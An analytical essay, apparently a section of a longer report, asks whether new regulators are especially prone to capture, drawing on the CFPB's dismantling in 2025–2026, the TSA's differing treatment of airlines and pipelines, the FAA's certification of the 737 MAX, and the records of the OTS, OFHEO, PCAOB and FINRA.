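Chopra lost his job at the end of January 2025. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became acting head on 7 February and within three days had ordered staff to stop work. The Federal Reserve OIG reports that the bureau dismissed 182 employees and moved to cancel almost all of its 525 contracts. In April it told more than 1,400 of its 1,623 remaining employees that they would lose their jobs.

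Some of this disrupted work that the law requires. For more than two weeks in February 2025, the bureau forwarded no consumer complaints to companies, which contributed to a backlog of about 16,400. When examinations resumed, examiners had to begin by reading each company a "humility pledge".

The employees' union sued, and a federal judge blocked the layoffs. An appeals panel ruled for the administration in August 2025, but its decision did not take effect while the union sought a rehearing. In 2026 the administration produced a smaller plan that would cut about two-thirds of the staff. That June, the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge and refused to let the cuts begin (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). The next month the judge approved an agreement between the bureau and the union to delay the layoffs until the Senate confirms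 a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

Vought also refused for months to request new money. The administration argued in November 2025 that the Federal Reserve had no earnings to share, but a judge rejected that argument. Independent funding protects a director from Congress, but it doesn't help an agency whose director doesn't want the money.

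The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published in December 2026, that the bureau had opened one enforcement case since adopting its new priorities. In earlier years it had opened between 8 and 56. It had also closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. Almost 40 per cent of the staff, 679 people, had retired or resigned by July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026) notes that the bureau had dismissed 16 of the dropped cases in a way that stops it from bringing them again.

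Two more of Barkow's protections have weakened. *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak, 2026) reports that the bureau withdrew from joint enforcement with the states, although some states have expanded their own work. In August 2026 the bureau also said it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that consumer advocates warned this would make patterns of misconduct harder to see.

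### Was the bureau unaccountable?

Industry and conservative critics had complained from the beginning that nobody could control the bureau. The Heritage Foundation's *New Consumer Bureau Will Run Free of Any Leash* called it "fully accountable to no one". The law professor Todd Zywicki argued in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: Savior or Menace?* that few agencies in American history had combined so much power with so little accountability. Neither the president nor Congress had much day-to-day control, and other financial regulators could overturn its rules only by a two-thirds vote of a joint council. The complaint has some substance. Cordray increased PHH's bill seventeenfold, and, according to CU Times' *CFPB annual report marks sharp pivot away from Biden administration* (2026), the bureau's present leadership thinks Chopra's enforcement often went beyond what the law allowed.

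Defenders replied that the bureau was less unusual than this suggests. The Federal Reserve and the OCC also operate without annual appropriations, and the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Constitutional and Accountable* argued that neither the bureau's funding nor its director's job protection violated the Constitution. Courts could correct the bureau, as they did in the PHH case, and Congress could repeal its rules.

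The critics were right that when one person controls an agency's rules, cases and budget, a single appointment can reverse all three, though this eventually hurt the bureau's supporters most. Cuaresma, who worked at the bureau from 2012 to 2015, argues in *Commissioning the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that a structure meant to keep politics out had the "perverse effect" of politicising the bureau. A commission with members from both parties would have acted more slowly under Cordray, and the bureau would probably have taken longer to dismantle under Vought.

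### Capture or political reversal?

The 2010 law provides a reasonable definition of the public interest for Carpenter and Moss's test, since it requires the bureau to enforce consumer finance laws and handle complaints. It sets no minimum number of cases or examinations, so a smaller programme could still be lawful. But one new enforcement case is so far below the historical range that a real shift away from that purpose is hard to dispute, although it is difficult to show what caused the shift.

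| Decision | Evidence of industry influence | Evidence that politicians would have done it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Congress repeals the arbitration rule (2017) | Banks and business groups lobbied for repeal | All but two Senate Republicans voted for it |
| Bureau drops the online lending case (2018) | Payday lenders had given money to Mulvaney's campaigns | Mulvaney had wanted to abolish the bureau |
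| Bureau stops nearly all work (2025) | Firms under investigation benefited | The president and Vought were openly hostile to the bureau |
| Bureau abandons the late-fee cap (2025) | Banks sued, and the bureau joined them in asking a judge to cancel the rule | Its new leaders opposed much of Chopra's work |

There is a serious case for blaming industry. Firms and trade groups spent years lobbying and suing, and Wilmarth points out that the financial sector strongly backed Republican candidates in 2010. In April 2018 Mulvaney told a bankers' conference that as a congressman he had not talked to lobbyists who never gave him money, but might talk to those who did. He added that he always saw constituents who came to his office. Elon Musk, whose company X was preparing a payments service, called for deleting the bureau in November 2024, and members of his government cost-cutting team entered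 it in February 2025.

The main argument against capture is timing. Financial firms lobbied under every president, but the bureau's overall direction changed when the presidency changed hands. If lobbying were enough to change the bureau's direction, it should have softened under Biden too, when firms had strong reasons to fight it. GAO's first report on the reorganisation, also titled *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), found that the bureau had acted largely in response to executive orders. Industry money may still help decide who becomes president or what candidates believe. To show that, a researcher would have to separate donations that changed minds from donations to politicians who already agreed.

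The administration also did things that lenders had little reason to want. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's curious resurgence* (Reiter, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the bureau was increasing its supervision of small institutions that serve low-income communities and had issued a rule making it harder for immigrants to borrow. That month it was also preparing to ask for information on credit-card late fees (Law360, *CFPB Eyes Credit-Card Late Fees For Possible Rulemaking*), only a year after it had helped the banks get rid of the cap on them. Not all firms wanted the bureau's work to disappear. In 2023 trade groups for mortgage lenders, home builders and estate agents warned the Supreme Court that throwing out the bureau's rules could disrupt the housing market.

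Political reversal therefore describes the bureau's retreats as a whole better than capture does. The late-fee cap is the best candidate for capture, because the banks sued for a particular result and then got the regulator's help. Even there, Bagley's question of what the agency would have done without industry pressure has no certain answer, since Vought's team was abandoning many rules at once.

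The bureau's youth doesn't seem to have made it easy to capture. It spent its first six years in open conflict with much of its industry, which Bernstein's theory predicts but Stigler's doesn't. But its later history doesn't fit Bernstein's theory well, because the bureau was still attracting plenty of attention when it retreated, and it recovered in 2021.

The next director may provide clearer evidence. Vought's time as acting head ended on 1 August 2026, and the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, took over, as Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*. Trump's nominee for the permanent post is Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. In September a Senate committee voted 13–11 to advance his nomination, while Democrats objected that he was too close to the industry, according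 to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). In December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, offered him "enthusiastic support" in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026).

Capital One has already benefited from the bureau's change of direction. In January 2025 the bureau under Chopra accused the bank of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest, and the new leadership dropped the case six weeks later. Johnson was not running the bureau then, so his nomination doesn't explain that decision. But if he rebuilt most of the bureau and still had it go easy on large card issuers, the case for capture would be much stronger, because hostility to the bureau itself could no longer explain the leniency.

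## What does the Transportation Security Administration show about one agency with several industries?

The consumer bureau and the Federal Reserve differed in their laws, funding and leaders as well as their ages, so it is hard to say how much age mattered. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) allows a closer comparison because the same leaders, at any given time, deal with airlines, airports, railroads and pipeline companies. Congress created the agency in November 2001. It imposed binding rules on aviation from the start but asked pipeline companies only for voluntary cooperation until 2021, a difference that its age can't explain.

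### Airport security before 2001

Before September 11, 2001, American airlines were responsible for screening their passengers. They usually hired private security companies to do it, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the standards and tested the screeners' performance. Airlines earned nothing from screening, so they had good reason to choose cheap contractors. Many screeners earned little more than the minimum wage, and turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126 per cent a year in the late 1990s.

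Yeoman (2002) reports in *Airline Insecurity* that during the 1990s federal inspectors could smuggle guns, hand grenades and bomb parts past checkpoints at every airport they visited. In a 1999 test they boarded 117 aircraft, and staff asked them for identification only a quarter of the time. Congress had told the FAA in 1996 to start certifying screening companies, but five years later the agency still had no final rule in force.

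The Nation's *Boodle & Airline Security* blamed capture, pointing out that airlines had lobbied for years against a federal takeover of screening. The FAA also had a "sometimes conflicting mandate" to regulate and promote aviation, according to *Adaptation*, a section of the 9/11 Commission's report. Carmichael, Kutz and Brown present both sides of the capture argument and trace the suspicion of capture to this conflicting mandate.

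The airlines' lobbying shows what they wanted, and years of weak screening suited them. But the FAA had its own reasons for worrying more about bombs than hijackers. Nobody had hijacked a domestic flight for a decade, and officials thought aircraft were more vulnerable to explosives than to guns. FAA rules allowed passengers to carry small knives, which the hijackers probably used, so even careful screeners might have let them through. Capture is therefore a better explanation for the bad screening of the 1990s than for the failure on September 11.

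After the September 11 attacks, the Senate voted 100–0 to make airport screeners federal employees. The House preferred contractors under federal supervision, but the final law largely followed the Senate bill. The law gave the TSA a year to take over the checkpoints and also made the agency responsible for security in every other form of transport.

### Different relationships with different industries

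The TSA runs screening itself at most airports, so airlines no longer have an incentive to save money on it, but the TSA has to judge its own work. In 2015, leaked results of covert tests showed that screeners had missed mock weapons and explosives in 67 of 70 attempts. No regulated firm was doing the screening, so capture is an unlikely explanation for that failure.

The TSA regulates airlines and airports through compulsory security programmes, inspections and fines. Even with these powers, it has depended on firms for information. The 2001 law let it charge airlines a fee based on what they had spent on screening in 2000. Airlines had told Congress that screening cost them about $1 billion a year, but once the fee depended on the figure, they reported about $319 million. Congress's auditors later estimated the cost at around $448 million.

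Railroads and pipelines got much less attention. Denbow (2024), testifying for the gas industry, told Congress that the public associates the TSA with airports and that most transport security funding has gone to aviation.

### Pipelines before the Colonial attack

American pipelines carry oil, gas and other hazardous products over more than 2.7 million miles. In 2007 Congress authorised the TSA to regulate their security, but the agency relied on voluntary guidelines, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines* (2021). It did not track whether companies had adopted its cybersecurity guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

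The TSA's security reviews of pipeline companies were voluntary as well, and very few people were available to carry them out. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) gives the number of full-time posts, excluding contractors, in the Pipeline Security Branch:

| Fiscal years | Staff in each year |
|---|---|
| 2010 and 2011 | 13 |
| 2012 and 2013 | 14 |
| 2014 | 1 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 6 |

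In 2014 the branch reviewed no companies' security policies. Officials blamed the drop in reviews around that time on travel restrictions during federal budget cuts and on an internal reorganisation. The branch partly recovered, completing 23 company reviews in the first ten months of fiscal 2018, enough to meet its target of reviewing each major company every two to three years. But FCW's *TSA's pipeline security team has five employees* (2019) reported that it was down to five employees by early 2019. The TSA planned to train more inspectors for pipeline work, though they would also have to cover other surface transport.

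The reviews also depended heavily on what companies told the agency. Operators decided which of their facilities were critical, and the TSA chose sites to inspect from their lists. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had listed no critical facilities. TSA officials replied that they had questioned these companies closely and that operators were best placed to judge. They also acknowledged that the agency's definitions could be clearer. An industry association was writing extra guidance on the definitions in consultation with the TSA, possibly only for the association's members.

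Neglect explains much of what looks like information capture here. Six of the ten operators GAO interviewed said that a lack of cybersecurity expertise among TSA staff and contractors could limit the agency's reviews. Companies that had deliberately kept their regulator weak would have had little reason to complain about this, although the complaint could also be an argument against giving the TSA a bigger role. The TSA had a detailed plan for assigning staff to airport screening but none for the agency as a whole.

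### Mandatory rules and their revision

In May 2021 criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Colonial shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week, which disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast. The company had earlier put off a voluntary TSA cybersecurity review, citing the pandemic.

Within three weeks the TSA issued its first compulsory cybersecurity directive for pipelines, using emergency powers that let it skip public comment. *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), a notice from the TSA's parent department, DHS, describes this May directive and a second one issued in July. The first required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator who was always available, and assess their own weaknesses. The second required specific protective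 measures, a plan for responding to attacks, and a yearly outside review of system design.

Companies objected to some of the details, and the TSA made concessions. In December 2021 it changed the deadlines for installing security updates. In May 2022 it extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours, matching the rule for other transport companies. That July it replaced many of the specific measures with required results, such as being able to keep a pipeline running safely after an attack on the company's office computers, and let companies choose how to achieve them.

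The revisions moved towards what the industry wanted, but they are weak evidence of capture. A hurried update can disrupt the equipment that controls a pipeline, so there was a sound technical case for more flexibility. Companies also had to get the TSA's approval for their plans and assess every year whether their measures worked. Whether the new approach was as strict in practice depends on how carefully the agency checked those plans, which depends on its staff.

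Railroads had less success resisting the directives. In November 2021 a representative of their trade association told a House committee that planned cybersecurity directives for rail were unnecessary and that the TSA had not answered the industry's own proposal (*TSA's new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR's Farmer tells Congress*, Progressive Railroading, 2021). The TSA issued the directives anyway.

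Emergency directives are temporary, so the TSA has had to keep renewing them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule for 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, including 115 pipeline systems, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. The TSA's head said in the agency's announcement (2024) that it had "collaborated closely with its industry partners". A TSA official acknowledged that companies' worries about how the government handles sensitive information had shaped the proposal (Livesay, 2024, *TSA official*). Pipeline groups still wanted changes, and in February 2025 they asked the agency to stop trying to align the rule with its aviation processes (Livesay, 2025, *Pipeline groups call for eliminating aviation sector alignment in TSA proposed cyber*).

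The pipeline rule was still not final in June 2026. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three rules that the TSA planned to issue that fiscal year, and this was not one of them. Political reversal is at least as likely a cause of the delay as industry pressure, because President Trump had ordered agencies across the government to cut regulation. The TSA had only proposed its rule when he took office, whereas the Coast Guard, also part of DHS, had published its own cybersecurity rule three days earlier. The Coast Guard's rule took effect in July 2025.

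### Who shaped the purchase of body scanners?

The best-known allegation of industry influence at the TSA concerns companies that sell it equipment. On Christmas Day 2009, a man tried to blow up a flight to Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. Afterward, Michael Chertoff, who had been homeland security secretary until January 2009, gave interviews calling for more body scanners. His consulting firm's clients included Rapiscan, which made them. L-3, the other main supplier, had used a former acting head of the FAA as a lobbyist.

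These connections gave suppliers access and Chertoff a financial interest, but they don't show that anyone changed the TSA's decisions. The agency had ordered 150 Rapiscan machines before the attack, and the attack was an obvious reason to buy more, because metal detectors can't find non-metallic explosives. The TSA also dropped Rapiscan's machines in 2013, when the company couldn't meet a congressional deadline for software that hid passengers' bodies. It kept L-3's scanners, which had such software.

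The evidence is stronger that the TSA bought the scanners without knowing enough about how well they worked. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, said it was unclear whether they would have detected the Christmas Day bomb. In later testimony about screening equipment generally, GAO reported that the TSA certified machines before installing them but had no process to ensure that they still met detection standards years later. These gaps may have helped suppliers, but the urgency after the attempted bombing could have led to the same purchases without any lobbying.

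### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The FAA kept responsibility for aircraft safety after 2001, and critics later accused it of capture in that role too. The agency was nearly sixty years old when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added to the design repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

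Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. 5CLPP's *Regulatory Capture at the FAA*, an article in a student journal, dates this kind of delegation to at least 1927, before the FAA existed. Until 2004 the FAA relied on individual engineers it had approved. A later system let Boeing select and manage the people who acted for the FAA. By the time of the crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

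The case for capture is fairly strong. Boeing had lobbied for more delegation, and a House committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. But Congress had also encouraged delegation, partly because the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A company has less need to deceive a regulator that already does what it wants. The deception fits information capture better, since the FAA depended on Boeing to explain the plane's design.

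The FAA became stricter after the crashes. It kept the MAX grounded for twenty months, and Congress gave it more control over the Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production. Two months later, Coopersmith still suspected that capture was behind a series of malfunctions that year (*It's Time for the FAA to Start Doing its Job (Again)*, 2024).

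### Attention and capacity

In 2014 the TSA had tens of thousands of airport screeners and one employee in its pipeline branch. The same agency oversaw both industries, so its age can't explain the gap. The most obvious explanation is public attention. Passengers see airport security every time they fly, while few people thought about pipeline hackers before the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. Risk may also explain some of the gap, since terrorists had repeatedly attacked aircraft.

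Changes in regulators' behavior over time also track the attention they receive more closely than their age. The TSA left its power to regulate pipelines largely unused for fourteen years, about as long as the much older Federal Reserve took to issue broad mortgage rules. A fuel shortage led the TSA to act when experience alone had not. The FAA likewise tightened its oversight of Boeing after disasters.

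The TSA could, within weeks, order pipeline companies to improve their security, but it needs skilled staff to check that they have. The FAA had far more experience than the TSA and still lacked enough people to check Boeing's work independently. Public attention can bring money for staff, though it may fade before the work is done, as the unfinished pipeline rule suggests. It can also rush an agency into buying equipment it hasn't tested well enough. Researchers who study salience have examined more systematically when public attention protects a regulator.

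This doesn't rule out an effect of age, since a fifty-year-old TSA might have been stricter or more lenient with every industry. But the new agency imposed compulsory rules on airlines while leaving compliance voluntary for pipelines, so it is hard to argue that being new made it either vulnerable or resistant to capture.

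## Why did some new financial regulators fail while others held?

A shortage of staff explains much of the TSA's weak oversight of pipelines, but it doesn't explain the failure of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS kept examiners permanently inside Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings bank, and still let the bank make risky loans until it collapsed in 2008. The OTS was one of four American financial regulators created between 1989 and 2007. The firms overseen by another, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), also collapsed that year. The other two, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), have had scandals but no comparable failure.

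| Regulator | Created | Who pays for it | Firms overseen | Can firms leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTS | 1989 | The thrifts it supervised | About 765 in 2009 | Yes, by changing charter |
| OFHEO | 1992 | Its two firms, within a budget set by Congress | 2 | No |
| PCAOB | 2002 | Listed companies and brokers | Roughly 1,500 audit firms, four of them dominant | Only by giving up audits of listed companies and brokers |
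| FINRA | 2007 | Its member firms | More than 3,000 brokerages | Only by giving up most brokerage work |

Age explains little of the difference between the new regulators that failed and those that held. It seems to matter more whether a firm could punish a strict regulator by taking its fees elsewhere or by getting Congress to keep the regulator weak.

### Washington Mutual

Thrifts are savings institutions that lend mostly for housing. After hundreds of them failed in the 1980s, Congress replaced their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, with the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The new agency's mission statement committed it to keeping thrifts sound and to encouraging "a competitive industry".

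The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the thrifts it regulated. Washington Mutual paid at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report on its two-year inquiry. On these figures, the other thrifts paid roughly $250,000 each on average, so the OTS could afford to lose almost any of them but not Washington Mutual.

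In 2005 the bank moved heavily into riskier mortgages. It estimated that subprime loans, made to borrowers with poor credit records, earned more than ten times the profit margin of government-backed loans. Thorson (2010), the Treasury's inspector general, told the subcommittee in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* that OTS examiners had noticed the main weaknesses early. They had criticised the bank's lending standards since at least 2003, and by 2007 they were spending more than 31,000 hours a year on the bank.

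But the OTS did not make the bank fix the problems. It rated Washington Mutual "fundamentally sound" every year from 2001 to 2007 and relied largely on the bank's own computer system to track whether the bank had dealt with examiners' findings. Thorson's staff checked eight status reports from that system and found an examiner's signature on only three.

The OTS took its first enforcement steps against Washington Mutual in 2008, and both were informal. The first was a board resolution that the bank drafted itself. Two OTS officials objected that it required no specific corrections, but the regional director approved it. The second was an agreement that originally required an outside review of the board's oversight, but the OTS dropped that requirement at the bank's request.

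The OTS resisted efforts by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured the bank's deposits, to examine the bank more closely. It initially refused to let the FDIC join an examination in 2006, and the next year it denied FDIC examiners access to the bank's home loan files. In September 2008 depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in little more than a week, and the OTS closed the bank.

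This evidence meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test than most allegations of capture do, because it shows the industry's aim, its action and the result. In 2006 the federal bank regulators were preparing joint guidance on risky mortgages, and Washington Mutual calculated that complying would cut its lending by a third. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) reported that the OTS argued against strict limits, using data the bank had supplied. The OTS then gave thrifts longer to comply than other regulators gave their banks.

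The role of the fees is less certain. In a 2007 email, OTS director John Reich called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent", which suggests that the bank's size affected how he saw it. But Levin, who led the inquiry, said only that the fees "may be" part of the explanation. Examiners gave another reason, that it was hard to justify tough action while the bank was making money and borrowers were paying. That reasoning contradicted the OTS's own handbook, but other regulators made the same mistake.

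### Backdated capital at IndyMac

IndyMac, another large thrift, failed in July 2008 at an estimated cost of $10.7 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Two months earlier, its auditors had proposed corrections that would have left its capital slightly below 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, the minimum for a "well-capitalized" thrift. It would then have needed the FDIC's permission to keep taking deposits through brokers, and it relied on $6.3 billion of such deposits.

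On 9 May IndyMac's chief executive asked the OTS's western regional director whether the thrift could count new money from its parent company as if it had arrived by 31 March, and the director agreed. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, just enough to qualify as well capitalized (Treasury Office of Inspector General, *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts*, 2009). The same director had approved Washington Mutual's resolution in March.

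The inspector general found backdating at five other thrifts. A senior OTS official in Washington had directed one of them to do it, while in another case the OTS made the thrift reverse the entry. Reich argued that the $18 million was "a relatively small factor" in IndyMac's failure, according to American Banker's *OTS Official Suspended for IndyMac Backdating*. He was probably right, since IndyMac had much bigger problems, but the episode is still good evidence of how the agency treated its thrifts, because officials helped a failing firm avoid a safeguard that another regulator would have applied.

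### Shopping for a regulator

American lenders could choose their regulator by choosing between federal and state charters, and between bank and thrift charters. In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender, moved its bank from the OCC, the regulator of national banks, to the OTS. The law professor Patricia McCoy told the Senate Banking Committee that the OTS had reportedly promised to be "less antagonistic" (McCoy (2009)). Countrywide's old regulators required it to record an immediate loss when it eased the terms of a loan, but HousingWire reported that the OTS might not require this if the property still covered the debt.

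The competition for charters affected rules for the whole industry. In 1996 the OTS declared that federal thrifts did not have to obey state lending laws. States then began passing tougher laws against abusive mortgages, and national banks lobbied the OCC for the same exemption. The OCC granted it in 2004. McCoy argues that both agencies had a financial motive, because they depended on fees and the exemption made their charters more attractive.

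The best evidence against this account is a study by Dain Donelson and David Zaring, which Zaring summarises in *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). They compared the share returns of listed thrifts and banks during 2008 and found that thrifts did only slightly worse, if at all. Institutions that had switched charters did no worse than others, although the samples were small.

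This finding is a reason not to treat the OTS as uniquely bad, but it is weaker evidence that switching was harmless. Many of the banks in such a comparison answered to the OCC, which was also funded by fees and feared losing banks, so the study may have compared two regulators with the same problem. Share returns also depend on many things besides supervision.

### The older regulators' record

The OCC was 126 years older than the OTS and made many of the same mistakes. By April 2010 Thorson's office had completed 17 reviews of failures that cost the insurance fund heavily, nine at OCC banks and eight at OTS thrifts. It repeatedly found that both agencies had spotted the warning signs but acted too late.

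McCoy also compared how many home loans were in arrears at four types of lender from 2006 to 2008. Federal thrifts had the worst record and national banks the second worst, while state-chartered banks had the best. She blames the exemption from state laws. Another possible reason is that the federal supervisors of state banks, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, didn't depend on fees from those banks. A bank that left the FDIC's supervision still had to pay it for deposit insurance. But state-chartered banks were usually smaller and less involved in risky mortgages, so the figures can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

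A regulator can fail even without this financial pressure. The Federal Reserve funds itself from its investments, yet it long neglected abusive mortgages. The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress concluded that regulators "had ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it, as quoted in ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*.

One of the commission's examples was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an agency dating from 1934 that failed at a new task. In 2004 it began supervising the five largest independent investment banks as whole groups. The programme was voluntary, and the banks could withdraw if they disliked the supervision. They joined mainly because European rules required them to have a supervisor of this kind. By the end of September 2008, one had failed, two had agreed to sell themselves to commercial banks, and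 the other two had moved under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman closed the programme that month and said that voluntary regulation did not work.

### Two powerful firms and Congress

OFHEO oversaw only Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-chartered private companies that bought mortgages from lenders and guaranteed them for investors. The companies could not choose another regulator, but they had great influence in Congress, which wrote the law governing OFHEO and approved its budget every year.

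The 1992 law set very low capital requirements and left OFHEO little room to raise them. *Testimony of James B. Lockhart* (2010) explains that the companies needed only $2.50 of capital for every $100 of mortgages they owned, and 45 cents for every $100 they guaranteed. In August 2008, a month before the government took them over, both still met the legal standard. OFHEO also lacked a bank regulator's power to close a failed firm and had to go through the Justice Department to sue.

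Lockhart, who became OFHEO's head in 2006, blames the companies' political power for the weakness of the 1992 law. He quotes an email in which a Fannie Mae executive recalled that the company used to "be able to write, or have written rules that worked for us". This fits statutory capture well, although the email describes the company's influence in general and doesn't mention that law. Lockhart also thinks Congress's control of OFHEO's budget held back the agency's early growth and may have contributed to the accounting scandals that followed.

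OFHEO missed the first of those scandals, at Freddie Mac, which came to light in 2003, when the agency was about ten years old. It then investigated Fannie Mae aggressively and met resistance in Congress. Senator Christopher Bond asked for an inquiry into how OFHEO had released damaging information about the company. The inquiry concluded that OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, had acted within his authority, but Bond accused the agency's leaders of misusing that authority (National Mortgage News). In November 2004 the legislators who controlled OFHEO's budget urged the president to replace those leaders. The legislators also cited OFHEO's failure at Freddie Mac, so some of the criticism was fair.

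In 2006 OFHEO fined Fannie Mae $400 million, stopped its mortgage holdings from growing, and kept in place an extra capital requirement of 30 per cent for both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Freddie Mac also agreed to limit its holdings, but only because Lockhart persuaded its board, since he had no power to order it. In August 2007 he refused a request from Fannie Mae, backed by members of Congress, to lift the limits. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission criticised OFHEO for loosening the limits later, while the companies were losing billions.

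Congress passed a stronger law in July 2008 and replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac 38 days later. OFHEO's leaders had resisted the two companies for at least four years, so it would be misleading to call OFHEO captured in that period. It was mostly trying to do its job under a law that the industry had helped to keep weak.

### Inspecting the auditors

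Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned that its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another's work. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audits of listed companies and can punish firms.

The PCAOB's founding law gave it some unusual protections. Only two of its five members may be accountants by profession, and an accountant who becomes chair must have been out of practice for at least five years. Audit firms don't supply most of its money, so a firm that dislikes an inspection can't reduce the PCAOB's income by leaving. In 2026 the main fee was to raise $280.3 million from listed companies and $25.7 million from brokers, according to Thomson Reuters (2026).

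These rules did not stop KPMG, one of the four largest firms, from obtaining the PCAOB's confidential inspection plans. The firm had been getting poor inspection results, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB official who brought with him a list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Another recruit supplied later lists, obtained from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. Partners used the 2016 list to recheck audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. In 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million for the scheme and for cheating on internal training tests.

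The theft is some of the clearest evidence that a revolving door can damage a regulator, because the prospect of a job led an official to leak its inspection plans. But it also suggests that the inspections worried KPMG, which would have had no need to steal the plans if its inspectors had been compliant.

Some research suggests that inspections improve audits. In a 2016 article in the Journal of Accounting and Economics, Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries whose governments kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors who were open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Other differences between the countries could explain part of this result, but a 2020 study by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett also found evidence of a benefit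 within the United States. Investors there reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

The PCAOB's record on punishment is weaker. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 defective audits by the four largest American audit firms in the board's inspection reports, but only 18 enforcement cases against the firms or their staff. Not every defective audit deserves a penalty, but the gap is large. After the SEC replaced the board's leaders in 2021, the board imposed much larger fines.

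The SEC's control over the board has made such changes easy. It appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2010 it has been able to dismiss members at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC. The plan failed because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill, but the SEC then changed the board itself:

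- It removed four of the five members and chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm EY, as chair (Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).
- It approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, which SEC chairman Paul Atkins called "an initial step" (Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*). The chair's pay fell by about half.

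The new board has continued in the same direction. In August 2026 it was preparing to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*), and in November it set a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

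Supporters of the cuts have a reasonable case. Atkins wanted a check on the burdens the board places on audit firms, and board members had earned more than $540,000 a year. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, one member argued that the board needed less money because inspectors had found fewer deficient audits two years in a row. But audits may have improved because of the inspections.

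Most of this looks like political reversal, since the SEC has changed the PCAOB's leaders under several presidents. The proposal on outside experts is the most likely case of capture because it would ease the burden on the largest firms in particular. To show capture, a researcher would need evidence that the proposal resulted from the firms' influence and not from the new members' general dislike of regulation.

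### A regulator that its industry pays for

FINRA oversees brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, and some proposals to regulate AI use it as a model. It began in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The association dated from 1939, so FINRA was new mainly in name and structure.

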